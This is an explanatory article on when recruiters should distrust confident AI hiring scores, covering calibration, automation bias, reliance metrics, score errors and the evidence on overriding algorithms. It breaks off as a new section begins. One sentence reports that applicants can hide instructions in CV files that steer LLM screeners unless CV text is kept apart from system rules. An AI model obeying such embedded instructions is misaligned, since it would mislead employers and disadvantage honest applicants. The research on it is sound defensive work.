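# Training recruiters to recognise when a confident AI score should not be trusted

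## What is a confident AI hiring score, and what does it mean to rely on it well?

An AI hiring score is a number, grade or label that a computer model gives a job applicant to indicate how well that person fits a particular job. Employers use these scores mostly for screening, when a recruiter cuts a large pile of applications down to the few people worth interviewing. "Recruiter" here means anyone on the hiring side who sees the model's output and decides who goes forward, including HR staff and the manager with the vacancy. Some scores are wrong but usually look just as certain on the screen as the right ones, so the practical question is whether training can teach people to tell them apart.

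Few researchers have studied that question in hiring. Most of the vocabulary comes from aviation and medicine, where psychologists studied how people misuse automated advice long before software ranked CVs. That vocabulary applies fairly well to hiring.

### One screening task, from the recruiter's chair

Suppose a hospital group advertises for a payroll manager and gets 200 applications in a week. Software processes all of them before the recruiter starts reviewing them. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. A parser extracts structured information, such as job titles and qualifications, from each CV and from the job description. Another component turns the text into vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar content. The scoring step compares each applicant's vector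 with the job's, or a large language model (LLM) processes both documents and produces a recommendation directly. The software then ranks the applicants, and the top of the ranking becomes the shortlist. The recruiter still makes the final decision.

The recruiter sees much less information than went into the score. Dayforce's *View Candidate Grades*, a help page from a maker of HR software, describes a typical screen, with a letter grade beside each name and a filter that hides everyone below a chosen grade. She can click on a letter to open a "report card", and she can assign a different grade if she disagrees. A decision that departs from the model's recommendation is called an override.

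She doesn't have to look past the letter, and people often don't. *Better Together* (2025), a study of an AI interviewing system from the recruitment platform micro1, describes a report with skill ratings, an overall score from 0 to 100, and a link to the interview video and full transcript. Recruiters typically don't open the link.

### Match scores, confidence scores and assured wording

If the payroll recruiter sees "92%" next to an applicant's name, the score probably doesn't mean there is a 92% chance that the applicant is suitable, though most people would read it that way.

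In most products, the score is a match score, the model's estimate of how well an applicant fits the job, given as a number or grade. It is not a probability unless someone has shown that it behaves like one, and vendors base it on different things. According to Workday's *Concept* page on its skills match, the software compares the skills in an application with those in the job requisition (the employer's internal record of the vacancy) and shows the result as Strong, Good, Fair or Low. The calculation ignores years of work experience, how long the applicant used a skill and how recently they acquired it. "Low" can also appear when the software could not calculate a match, for instance because the application is not in English. Eightfold rates the "predicted degree of match" between a person and a job from 0 to 5 in half steps. Oracle's *Understand Top Candidate Suggestions* describes a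 rating of zero to three stars for each of profile, education, experience and skills.

Dayforce's grade, by contrast, comes from a model that learns from the employer's own records, according to Dayforce's *How Candidate Grades Are Determined*. Applicants whom recruiters moved forward count as positive examples, those they declined before the interview stage count as negative ones, and each element of the grade is weighted by how likely it is to lead to an interview. An A is therefore partly a forecast of what the employer's recruiters would have done anyway. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show how well the person would run a payroll.

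In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of recruitment AI, Zhao and Wei (2026) object to the single "AI match score" and instead separate qualification (evidence that a person meets the job's criteria), preference (whether applicant and employer would want each other) and selection (the filtering that determines who gets access to the job). A model can predict one of these well and another poorly, and the recruiter can't tell from the score alone which one it measures.

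Percentages make the confusion worse. Candidately's *How to interpret AI search results*, a guide for users of a recruitment tool, labels match scores of 80–100% "High" but warns that the score is "relative, not absolute". An applicant at 85% ranks above one at 70%, but the score does not mean that 85 out of 100 such applicants would be suitable.

Strictly, a confidence score is the probability a model gives that its output is correct, such as "90% sure this applicant is suitable". Anyone who later learns the outcomes can check it. Some products use the term differently. In interviewstream, a video-interview product, a percentage called "Confidence Score" appears beside each AI-written summary of an applicant's answers. It measures how closely the summary matches what the applicant said, so an accurate summary of a terrible answer would get a high score.

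Many tools now also convey confidence through a few LLM-written sentences next to the score, with phrases like "an outstanding fit with deep payroll expertise." Because such a phrase gives no number, nobody can test it against outcomes until they decide how often an "outstanding fit" should work out. Fluent wording is not evidence for a recommendation, and one of the failures Zhao and Wei want evaluators to look for is a persuasive recommendation whose decisive claim has no source.

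A confidence display is any way of showing users how certain a prediction is, whether by percentage, colour, grade or tone. The choice of display can change what people decide even when the prediction stays the same.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 90 in 100 of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct, and the same match holds at every other confidence level it uses.

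Suppose a model rates each of 100 applicants as suitable with 90% confidence, but only 70 prove suitable. The model is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A recruiter who takes the 90% at face value and invites all 100 would expect 10 mistaken invitations but get 30, three times as many.

Knowing about the gap is of limited help to her, because all 100 applicants carry the same label and she can't use it to tell the 30 from the 70. Good calibration alone is also of limited use. If 70 of every 100 applicants are suitable, a model that gives every applicant a score of 70% is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them. Conversely, a match score that can't be read as a probability may still put the better applicants nearer the top. Calibration and ranking are separate properties, so a vendor's evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

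Hiring also makes calibration hard to check. An employer learns how the people it hired performed, but almost nothing about the people it turned away. It can therefore get some idea of whether "90% sure: suitable" is right about 90% of the time, but "90% sure: unsuitable" may go unchecked for years. Zhao and Wei warn against treating the unobserved outcomes of rejected candidates as failures.

### Relying badly and relying well

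The best-known name for what can go wrong is automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), an experiment on biased hiring algorithms, takes its definition from the psychologist Mosier and her colleagues, who describe people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, people rely on the system's output instead of looking at and weighing the information themselves. The EU's AI Act more briefly describes a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, a definition that Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, consider legally convenient but scientifically simplified. The difference matters when a recruiter reads the whole application, thinks hard about it, and still agrees with a wrong grade. She has made a mistake, but it isn't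 clear that she has shown automation bias on the psychologists' definition.

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, someone follows a wrong recommendation. For example, the payroll model gives an A to an applicant whose CV mentions the right software but who has never run a payroll, and the recruiter invites him because of the grade. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the model gives a D to a woman who ran a factory's wages office for twelve years, and nobody opens her file because the recruiter has filtered the list to A and B.

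Omission errors are harder to notice because the recruiter is never aware of making a decision. Normal use of these tools also makes them more likely. On its *Concept* page for HiredScore, which grades applicants from A to D, Workday recommends grades as the most efficient way to screen and suggests filtering to focus on priority applicants. Workday concedes on the same page that people graded C or D might still be a great fit. Its example is an engineer with a lesser degree and fewer years of experience than the advert asked for, but more relevant experience, whom a recruiter would miss by reading only the As and Bs.

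Overreliance means accepting output that is wrong. Both payroll errors above are examples, since a recruiter who doesn't open an application graded D has in effect accepted the grade. Underreliance means rejecting output that is right. For example, the model might give an A to an applicant with an odd career path who would do the job very well, but the recruiter rejects him because she distrusts the software or dislikes odd career paths. This harms the employer and the applicant as much as a wrong grade would have.

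Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) adopts a two-part definition in which people must be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and must act on that distinction. A recruiter might manage only the first part, sensing that a grade is wrong but letting it stand because there are 150 applications left and an override needs explaining.

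### How to judge whether training worked

Employers can try to improve reliance in several ways. They can warn recruiters that the model makes mistakes. They can use error exposure, which is practice in which recruiters see wrong outputs and learn afterwards that they were wrong. Or they can teach AI literacy, which is knowledge of how AI systems in general work and fail. Whichever method they use, it is misleading to judge its success only by counting how many wrong recommendations recruiters accept before and after the training.

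Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed a better framework based on signal detection theory. The theory describes how people pick a signal out of noise, as when a radar operator decides whether a blip is an aircraft. Here the signal is an error in the AI's output, whether the output is inaccurate or unfair. Two separate quantities describe the person checking the output. Sensitivity is how well she can tell wrong output from right. Response bias, or the criterion, is how readily she reports an error given the evidence, and so how ready she generally is to accept the model's output.

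Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, put this into numbers for people who receive AI advice. Let H be the share of right recommendations that a person follows (the hit rate) and F the share of wrong ones (the false alarm rate). Then:

- sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)
- criterion: c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that Z(0.5) is 0, Z(0.8) is about 0.84 and Z(0.95) is about 1.64. A d′ of zero means that the person follows wrong advice exactly as often as right advice. A negative c means a general leaning towards acceptance, and a positive c a leaning towards rejection. (If one counts a caught error as the hit, as Langer and colleagues do, c changes sign and d′ stays the same.)

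In this example, an AI makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. A decision is correct when the recruiter accepts a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one. The table compares an untrained recruiter's decisions with two possible results of a training course.

| Recruiter | Right ones accepted (of 80) | Wrong ones accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
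| Before training | 76 (95%) | 16 (80%) | 80 | 0.80 | −1.24 |
| Merely more suspicious | 64 (80%) | 10.4 (52%) | about 74 | 0.79 | −0.45 |
| Has learned to discriminate | 76 (95%) | 10 (50%) | 86 | 1.64 | −0.82 |

The share of wrong recommendations accepted falls from 80% to 52% after one course and from 80% to 50% after the other, so a trainer who looked only at this measure would rate both courses equally good. But the suspicious recruiter now makes about six more mistakes per 100 than before the course, while the discriminating one makes six fewer. The two courses differ in the d′ column. Suspicion changed only the criterion, not sensitivity, so the recruiter rejected 12 more right recommendations to catch five or six more wrong ones.

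The untrained recruiter's score of 80 is no better than what an employer would get by accepting every recommendation unread. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several levels of effective human oversight. The most demanding is synergy, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Of the three recruiters in the table, only the one who learned to tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones improves on the model's accuracy.

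Suspicion can still be the better approach in some cases. With the acceptance rates in the table, the suspicious recruiter does better than the untrained one once fewer than about 65 in 100 recommendations are right. She also does better at 80 in 100 if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than roughly twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, which could well be true for some jobs. Berger and colleagues reach a compatible result from their model: a neutral criterion works best when person and AI are about equally accurate, and the more accurate the AI is by comparison, the more people benefit from leaning towards acceptance. In an extreme case from one of their datasets, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own, against 87% for the AI, and would have done much better just by taking more of its advice. A recruiter therefore needs a fair idea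 of how often her particular tool is right before she can know how wary to be.

The criterion can also shift unnoticed, because accuracy may not change with it. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 adults in the UK judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Here signal detection describes the task itself, so c measures how much evidence people wanted before declaring a theme present. Those who received recommendations wanted less evidence than those who worked without AI (c was lower by 0.19 with a bare recommendation and 0.34 with an added explanation), but the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or d′. Participants who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion. Judging word sets is very different from judging CVs, but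 if something similar happens in screening, an employer who tracks only the share of correct decisions could miss a change in how much evidence its recruiters want before calling someone suitable.

### What experimenters actually count

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found little agreement on how to measure it. Sixteen report the accuracy of final decisions, which can be high for someone who simply follows a good model. Eight report the agreement fraction (how often people's decisions match the AI's), and eight report the switch fraction (how often people change their first decision after seeing the AI's). Neither fraction depends on whether the AI was right, so a rise in either could mean that reliance has improved or worsened. Many experimenters also ask participants how much they trust the system, but this measures their attitude rather than how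 they use the AI. A recruiter who says they are more sceptical after a course may still accept the same grades as before.

Rates of overreliance and underreliance take correctness into account, but they don't show whether the AI changed the decision. If the recruiter would have invited the A-grade applicant who had never run a payroll even without the software, her acceptance of the grade still counts as overreliance.

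In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues introduced two measures that use only the cases where a person's first decision conflicts with the AI's advice. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often the person switched to the AI's advice when she was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often she kept her decision when she was right and the AI was wrong. Someone who relies on AI well scores high on both, while someone who is merely stubborn scores high only on RSR.

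Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 judgments from 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, though none on hiring. When the AI disagreed with someone's first judgment and was right, people adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. Their stubbornness lowered their accuracy overall, even though the 80% looks like vigilance on its own. In every 100 cases, the AI disagreed and was right in about 21, and disagreed and was wrong in about 13. People ended up right in 17 or 18 of those 34 disagreements, but would have been right in 21 if they had switched every time. For people like these, a course that taught only wariness would probably have reduced accuracy further.

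To measure RAIR and RSR, someone must record the recruiter's decision before she sees the score. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review worked this way. Ordinary hiring software shows her the score from the start, so an employer that wanted these measures would have to hide the scores for at least part of a training exercise.

All of these measures also require knowing which recommendations were wrong, and in hiring that is often open to dispute. Recruiters disagree with each other, and even their agreement doesn't show that a recommendation was right, because, as Zhao and Wei point out, their judgments may carry past inequities. One workaround is to introduce the errors deliberately. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach showed some participants scores that favoured certain applicants over similarly qualified ones, and let them edit the scores. The experimenter can then tell an error from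 a difference of opinion, because equal qualifications should earn equal scores. Another problem is that 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested laypeople or online crowd workers, many of them on tasks unrelated to their expertise.

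## When should a recruiter distrust a confident score?

A recruiter can learn to tell wrong scores from right ones only if the wrong ones differ in some way that she can see. If the software dropped half of an applicant's work history, for example, she can find the missing half in the CV. Other errors can't be seen in the file. When a model underrates people who phrase their answers cautiously, their scores look like any others. A course would have to teach where confident errors come from and which of them a recruiter can catch. It would also have to teach her when to leave the score alone, because people who overrule tests and formulas have a poor record.

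### An unusual career

One of the 200 applicants for the hospital group's payroll job is a man who ran the pay office of an army regiment for nine years but has never held a job with "payroll" in its title. If the model was trained on civilian careers, its training data contain almost nobody like him. The model still gives him a score, but the score doesn't show how few similar cases it is based on.

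Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025), in *Humble AI in the real-world*, tried to make that hidden uncertainty visible on a widely used hiring platform. They point out that someone with a non-traditional background is less likely to rank highly. For each job, they assumed a pool of 1,000 candidates and a recruiter who looks at 50 of them. They blanked out random features of each profile and rescored it, which gave every candidate a spread of possible scores instead of one. They then drew repeatedly from those spreads to estimate the probability that a candidate would come first, second, third and so on. Most candidates were indistinguishable because their likely ranks overlapped so much.

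For a "payroll implementation specialist", the ordinary ranking and the one that allowed for uncertainty had a Jaccard similarity of 0.25, so the two lists of 50 shared 20 names. For a sales executive, the similarity was 0.01, or about one shared name. These figures don't show which list was better, because nobody knew who would have done the jobs well, and they probably depend on how much the researchers altered the profiles. But in a simulation where the true order was known, the ranking that allowed for uncertainty came considerably closer to it.

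A recruiter can see that a candidate's career is unusual, but not whether the model's grade is wrong. The recruiter should therefore treat the grade as less informative for that candidate than for the others, whether it is an A or a D.

### Text the software misread

Another applicant laid out her CV in two columns. The parser reads straight across the page and attaches the dates of one job to the title of another. Her twelve years as a payroll supervisor become two, and she gets a D even if every later step works perfectly.

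Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, measured how much presentation alone can affect a CV's score. They invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote five versions of each CV, using bullet points, padding, paragraphs, AI-polished prose, and the jumbled text that faulty extraction produces. An automatic check removed versions that changed the facts. Six small language models then scored the CVs one at a time, and the researchers compared the scores in pairs. Depending on the model, between 28% and 46% of the comparisons came out differently when only the presentation had changed. The best model at ranking the stronger candidate first did so 78% of the time, but 30% of its comparisons still changed.

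For one model, the researchers found that extraction noise changed the most comparisons (47%), followed by AI polishing (40%). A change can correct an old mistake as well as introduce a new one, and moving into or out of a tie also counts as a change. The models were also far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, which may well handle clumsy prose better. But if a product uses a separate parser, a better language model can't restore text that the parser dropped.

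This error suits training better than any other here, because the recruiter can compare the software's version of the work history with the CV.

### A model that copies past decisions

Some grades, such as Dayforce's, are partly predictions of what the employer's own recruiters would have done. If the hospital group's recruiters have favoured people from large accounting firms for years, an applicant from one of those firms will tend to get an A, whether or not such people are good at payroll.

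Learning from what recruiters do is also difficult, according to Zhao and Wei, because the records mix up exposure, preference and qualification. A recruiter who never clicked on an applicant may have thought her unsuitable, or may never have scrolled down to her name, and the log looks the same in both cases. Zhao and Wei don't accept a model's accuracy in predicting these logs as proof of better hiring.

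This error is unusually hard for a recruiter to catch because it resembles her own. The A for the applicant from the accounting firm looks right to her because habits like hers produced it, so studying the file more closely won't help. She could learn to ask what outcome the model predicts, and to distinguish sharply between "got an interview" and "did the job well".

### Errors that fall unevenly on groups

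Two payroll applicants give the same correct answer in an automated interview. One says "I reconcile the ledger first" and the other says "I think I'd probably start with the ledger." *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) reports that language models systematically preferred confident answers to hedged ones of equal quality. If one group of applicants hedges more than another, its members will get lower scores for equally good answers.

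*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four language models on CVs that were identical except for the Indian name on them. On average, there was no statistically significant difference in scores between surnames from officially protected castes and tribes and other surnames, but individual scores could still differ sharply. One model scored a mid-level IT CV, with two required qualifications removed, at 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. The researchers picked out such examples afterwards, and some went the other way, so they show how far a score can move but not how often this happens.

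The direction of the error also varies. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of equally qualified applicants, where the right response was to decline to choose. When the CV signalled race or gender outright, for instance through an award from a professional association, the models wrongly preferred a white man in 14% of cases and applicants from the other groups in 24% on average. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), written by the developers of a competing hiring model, reports instead that certain language models severely underrate candidates from specific minority groups.

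A course therefore can't give recruiters a correction to apply by hand, such as adding a grade for one group. Recruiters also can't see the pattern by reading files one at a time, so somebody has to compare many scores. This comparison matters because biased recommendations also affect the people who review them.

### How much a language model's stated confidence is worth

If asked how sure it is of its judgement, a language model will usually give a percentage. Researchers have mostly checked these percentages on tasks other than hiring. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions, following an analysis plan registered in advance. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

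The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, much as people are, and the average doesn't show this. In the hardest version of one task, guessing a stranger's age at death to within a year, their stated confidence was 34%, but their true chance of being right was under 10%. One explanation is that confidence falls less than accuracy as questions get harder. If the same holds for CVs, stated confidence will be most inflated for borderline applicants, for whom recruiters most need help.

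The reliability of stated confidence also varies a great deal between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 difficult multiple-choice questions and computed a Brier score for each. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best with 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had internet access. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a newer release than several models that beat it. Better models have come out since, but a recruiter who doesn't know which model her software runs on probably still can't know how far to trust its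 "90% sure".

Even for a single model, whether to distrust a confident score depends on how the software obtains it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied an AI that placed puzzle pieces on a person's instructions. The model's internal probabilities for its actions averaged 97%, but it placed the right piece only 53% of the time. When the researchers asked the model separately how likely each piece was to be the intended one, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 44 percentage points to 15.

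Grading answers and sorting research abstracts are closer to CV screening. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) found an average gap between stated confidence and accuracy of about 14 points for large models and 20 for small ones, though asking the model for its confidence was still the best calibrated of the methods compared. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) studied models that sort abstracts for literature reviews where, much as in recruitment, only a few items in a large set are worth keeping. The models that found nearly all the relevant abstracts were often among the worst calibrated, and the study advises against relying on a single model's stated confidence.

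The best recent evidence on CV scores comes from Roy and colleagues, who built 210 CVs for 14 jobs by taking a CV that met every requirement and then removing required qualifications or adding preferred ones. They asked four models to score each CV from 0 to 100 and to decide whether to shortlist or reject it. The score that best separated a model's shortlisted applicants from its rejected ones was 53 for one model and 73 for two others. An applicant given 65 by all three would therefore tend to be shortlisted by the first and rejected by the other two.

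A recruiter who reads only the recommendation can miss that an applicant lacks required qualifications. In one example, removing three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV lowered one model's average score from 72 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the applicant every time. When asked to mark each requirement as present or absent, the four models identified missing ones between 26% and 87% of the time. Applicants can also write for the model instead of the recruiter, even by hiding instructions in the file. Roy and colleagues found that such instructions often worked unless the system kept CV text clearly separate from its own rules.

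Castleman and colleagues found more favourable results when they showed models two CVs that differed by one, two or three relevant qualifications. With a difference of three, the best models picked the stronger applicant about 99% of the time. With a difference of one, Claude Sonnet 4 did so about 90% of the time, GPT-5 about 87% and the smaller GPT-4o-mini about 55%. Most failures were refusals to choose, and nearly all the models rarely picked the weaker applicant. This is reassuring only where the software allows a model to abstain. A product that has to grade every applicant produces a number even when the applicants are too close to call. Performance also dropped by 9 percentage points on average with real CVs, which people had posted on Reddit.

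Sometimes a confident label carries no information because the model gives it to every candidate. In *You Are Rejected!* (2025), nine models acted as an HR manager and assessed completed hiring questionnaires. None rated any candidate "Not Recommended", and two rated every candidate "Strongly Recommend".

*When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) gives two reasons not to expect much from rerunning the model to check a doubtful score. A model can be consistent without having enough evidence for its verdict, and inconsistency is not a dependable sign of error. In a test with synthetic interview answers, one version of the system withheld a recommendation unless three rewordings of the same answer led to the same result. This blocked 11 further decisions, 10 of which had agreed with the reference judgement. AI also helped produce the reference judgements, so the figures are only indicative.

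### Why a top score overstates even when the model is sound

Now suppose that none of this has gone wrong and the scores correlate 0.4 with later job performance. Measure both in standard deviations from the average of the applicant pool, and assume that they follow the usual bell-shaped pattern (a bivariate normal distribution). Expected performance is then the correlation multiplied by the score:

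- an applicant whose score is 2 above average: 0.4 × 2 = 0.8
- an applicant whose score is 1 above average: 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

In a pool of 200, only four or five people would score 2 or more standard deviations above average. They are in the top 2 or 3% by score, but their expected performance is at about the 79th percentile. The score reflects some things that matter for the job and some that don't, such as a lucky choice of words. The highest scorers tend to have both in their favour, but only the things that matter for the job affect how well they do it.

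The applicant with the outstanding score is expected to outperform the one with the merely good score by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Each applicant's actual performance varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.4²) = √0.84, or about 0.92, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(0.84 + 0.84) = √1.68, or about 1.30. The expected difference is therefore 0.4 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 0.31 standard deviations above zero. On the normal curve, this means the applicant with the outstanding score does better about 62% of the time.

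| Correlation of score with performance | Expected performance at a score of +2 | Chance of beating an applicant at +1 | Chance of performing below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.32 | 55% | 37% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 62% | 19% |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 70% | 7% |

A correlation of 0.4 is a generous assumption for a score based on a CV. *Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (Sackett, Demeke and colleagues, 2023) combined 153 samples totalling over 40,000 people and found an average correlation of 0.16 between cognitive ability and job performance, before corrections for factors such as unreliable performance ratings.

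Unlike a rank, a letter grade or a match score, a calibrated probability already allows for this shrinkage towards the average. Shrinkage is a reason to keep several applicants under consideration and to interview the top one as seriously as the rest. Shrinkage alone doesn't justify putting the lower-scoring applicant first, since 62% is still better than a coin toss.

Ranking applicants by expected performance can give a different order from ranking them by score when the score is less informative for some applicants than for others. Suppose the score's correlation with job performance is 0.4 for conventional payroll careers and only 0.2 for careers like the army paymaster's, and that both groups do the job equally well on average. If the paymaster scores 2 above average, his expected performance is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, slightly lower than the 0.48 expected of a conventional applicant who scores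 1.2 above. If he scores 2 below average, his expected performance is slightly higher than that of a conventional applicant who scores 1.2 below.

### Why employers rarely find their model's errors

An employer will eventually notice if its model was wrong to give the new payroll manager an A. But it never sees how rejected applicants would have performed, so it doesn't find out when a D was a mistake. For the same reason, Nair and colleagues could not validate their uncertainty estimates on real applicants.

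An employer can't easily tell whether scores predict performance by looking only at the people it hired, because they all had high scores. If scores correlate 0.4 with performance among all applicants and the employer hires at random from the top tenth, the correlation among those hired will be only about 0.18. A sound model therefore looks weak in these data, and the employer needs data on many hires to distinguish it from a useless one.

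The recruiter's own experience is skewed in the same way. She will see some A-grade hires disappoint, but she will rarely find out that a D-grade applicant would have excelled. If the vendor trains the next version of the model on her decisions, an applicant she wrongly rejected may become one of its examples of an unsuitable applicant.

To test a model without outcome data, Castleman and colleagues construct pairs of CVs in which one contains everything in the other plus something relevant, so the right answer is known in advance. An employer could build such pairs from its own job adverts to check whether a model reads qualifications correctly, but they can't show whether those qualifications make anyone good at a job such as payroll.

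### Does overriding the score help?

Scores can be wrong in many ways, but the best evidence from real hiring suggests that recruiters should not overrule them more often. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire about their skills, their personality and how they would handle situations at work. An algorithm based on how earlier workers had performed then rated each applicant green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged hiring managers to use these ratings but let them hire whomever they liked.

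The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. That is a valuable gain in jobs where the median worker left after 99 days and spent the first weeks in paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues then looked at exceptions, meaning cases where a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. They divided the number of exceptions each manager made by the largest number possible given the applicants and vacancies. This rate averaged 22%. They reasoned that a manager may overrule a test because she knows something the test doesn't measure, or because she is biased or mistaken. If better knowledge were the main reason, managers who made more exceptions should have hired better workers.

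Among the 445 managers, a rate of exceptions to the test's recommendations one standard deviation higher was associated with about 6% shorter tenure among the people hired, even after adjusting for location, local unemployment and the mix of colour ratings in the applicant pool. Exceptions also offset much of the test's benefit. At locations with an average exception rate, testing increased tenure by about 0.23 log points, and each additional standard deviation in the exception rate reduced that gain by 0.14.

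The study also covers some applicants whom managers passed over but the same firm hired in a later month. Passed-over green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Passed-over greens also stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on. The researchers found no sign that managers' exceptions raised output per hour, which could have made up for shorter stays, though they had output data for about a quarter of all hires.

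The study was limited because it did not randomly assign managers to make more or fewer exceptions. Its data also omit job offers, so some apparent exceptions were probably cases where green applicants had turned the job down, although the result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as vacancies. The jobs were simple, and Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's private impressions may be more useful in skilled work. In an interview for Analysis Group's *The Hiring Revolution*, Hoffman said that the pattern varied across managers and that much depends on how an employer designs and monitors the process. The biggest limit here is that the study's test had a demonstrated link to how long people stayed, while a language model's match score may have no demonstrated link to any outcome.

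Older research on formulas is consistent with the finding. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled studies that compared experts' judgement with a fixed rule for combining information about applicants. The experts did consistently worse, even when they knew the job and the organisation well. According to the abstract, reprinted by Decision Science News, the rule improved the prediction of job performance by more than 50%.

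The usual explanation for why formulas are hard to beat is that, unlike people, they give the same fact the same weight every time. The small models that Chen and Xiao tested lacked this consistency and gave the same facts different weight depending on the layout of the page. This is a reason to be cautious about extending the result to language models.

### Which overrides have a case

The research on formulas gives a recruiter little reason to think she will do better than a validated score by weighing the same facts differently. It applies much less to a recruiter who has a fact the score left out, because it is about how to weigh information. So a recruiter has good reason to override a score when she can point to something that the model lacked or misread and that a colleague could check.

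The payroll supervisor with the two-column CV is the clearest example, because the recruiter can point to the line showing twelve years. Another would be an A-grade applicant whose CV lists the right payroll software, but who explains on the phone that she has used it only to download her own payslips. By contrast, a recruiter who marks someone down for a gap between jobs is usually reweighing information the model already had, as the managers with high exception rates may well have been doing.

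A missing fact needs more care. Alsayed separates answers that show bad practice from answers that don't show enough, and argues that treating the second kind like the first turns uncertainty into an unjustified verdict on the person. Metaview's *AI score overrides*, a software vendor's guide for recruiters, similarly advises them to ask about a required qualification on a screening call if the application doesn't mention it, rather than count the omission as a fail. It also advises against rejecting a highly rated applicant on a hunch. The guide offers advice rather than evidence, but it fits the research fairly well.

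The army paymaster is a harder case. The model had the facts about him and may have weighed them badly, but the recruiter's feeling that regimental pay is much like hospital pay is only a judgement. She can replace some of it with facts by asking how many people he paid, under what rules and with what software. A structured interview, with the same questions and scoring for every candidate, would be better still. SIOP's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, a summary from the professional society for work psychologists, reports that structured interviews were the strongest predictors of job performance in a large re-analysis.

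The stage of hiring also matters. Hoffman and colleagues counted people whom managers hired against the test's advice. Moving a D-grade applicant to a screening call is a much smaller risk, since it takes perhaps half an hour and produces new information, whereas rejecting an A-grade applicant at that stage produces none. It therefore seems reasonable for a recruiter to require less evidence to give someone a second look than to turn someone away.

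This rule is an inference, because neither Hoffman and colleagues nor Kuncel and colleagues separated overrides based on a checkable fact from other overrides. Nobody knows how much better the fact-based ones turn out. The rule also misses some errors. A recruiter can't prove from any single file that a model copies old hiring habits or marks down one group of applicants.

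## Do recruiters follow AI recommendations that are wrong?

Recruiters often follow wrong recommendations, but the size of the effect varies widely. In studies of hiring, an AI's advice shifted people's choices by between about 5 and about 40 percentage points. The largest shift was among members of the public and the smallest among HR and banking professionals, but the tasks also differed, so this doesn't show that professionals are harder to mislead. In another experiment, professionals who screen applicants ranked the weaker of two applicants first more than half the time when an algorithm recommended that person.

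### When the AI prefers one group

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested what happens when an AI favours applicants of one race. They recruited 575 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and 528 provided usable data. The participants were not professional recruiters, although many had a little experience of hiring or managing people.

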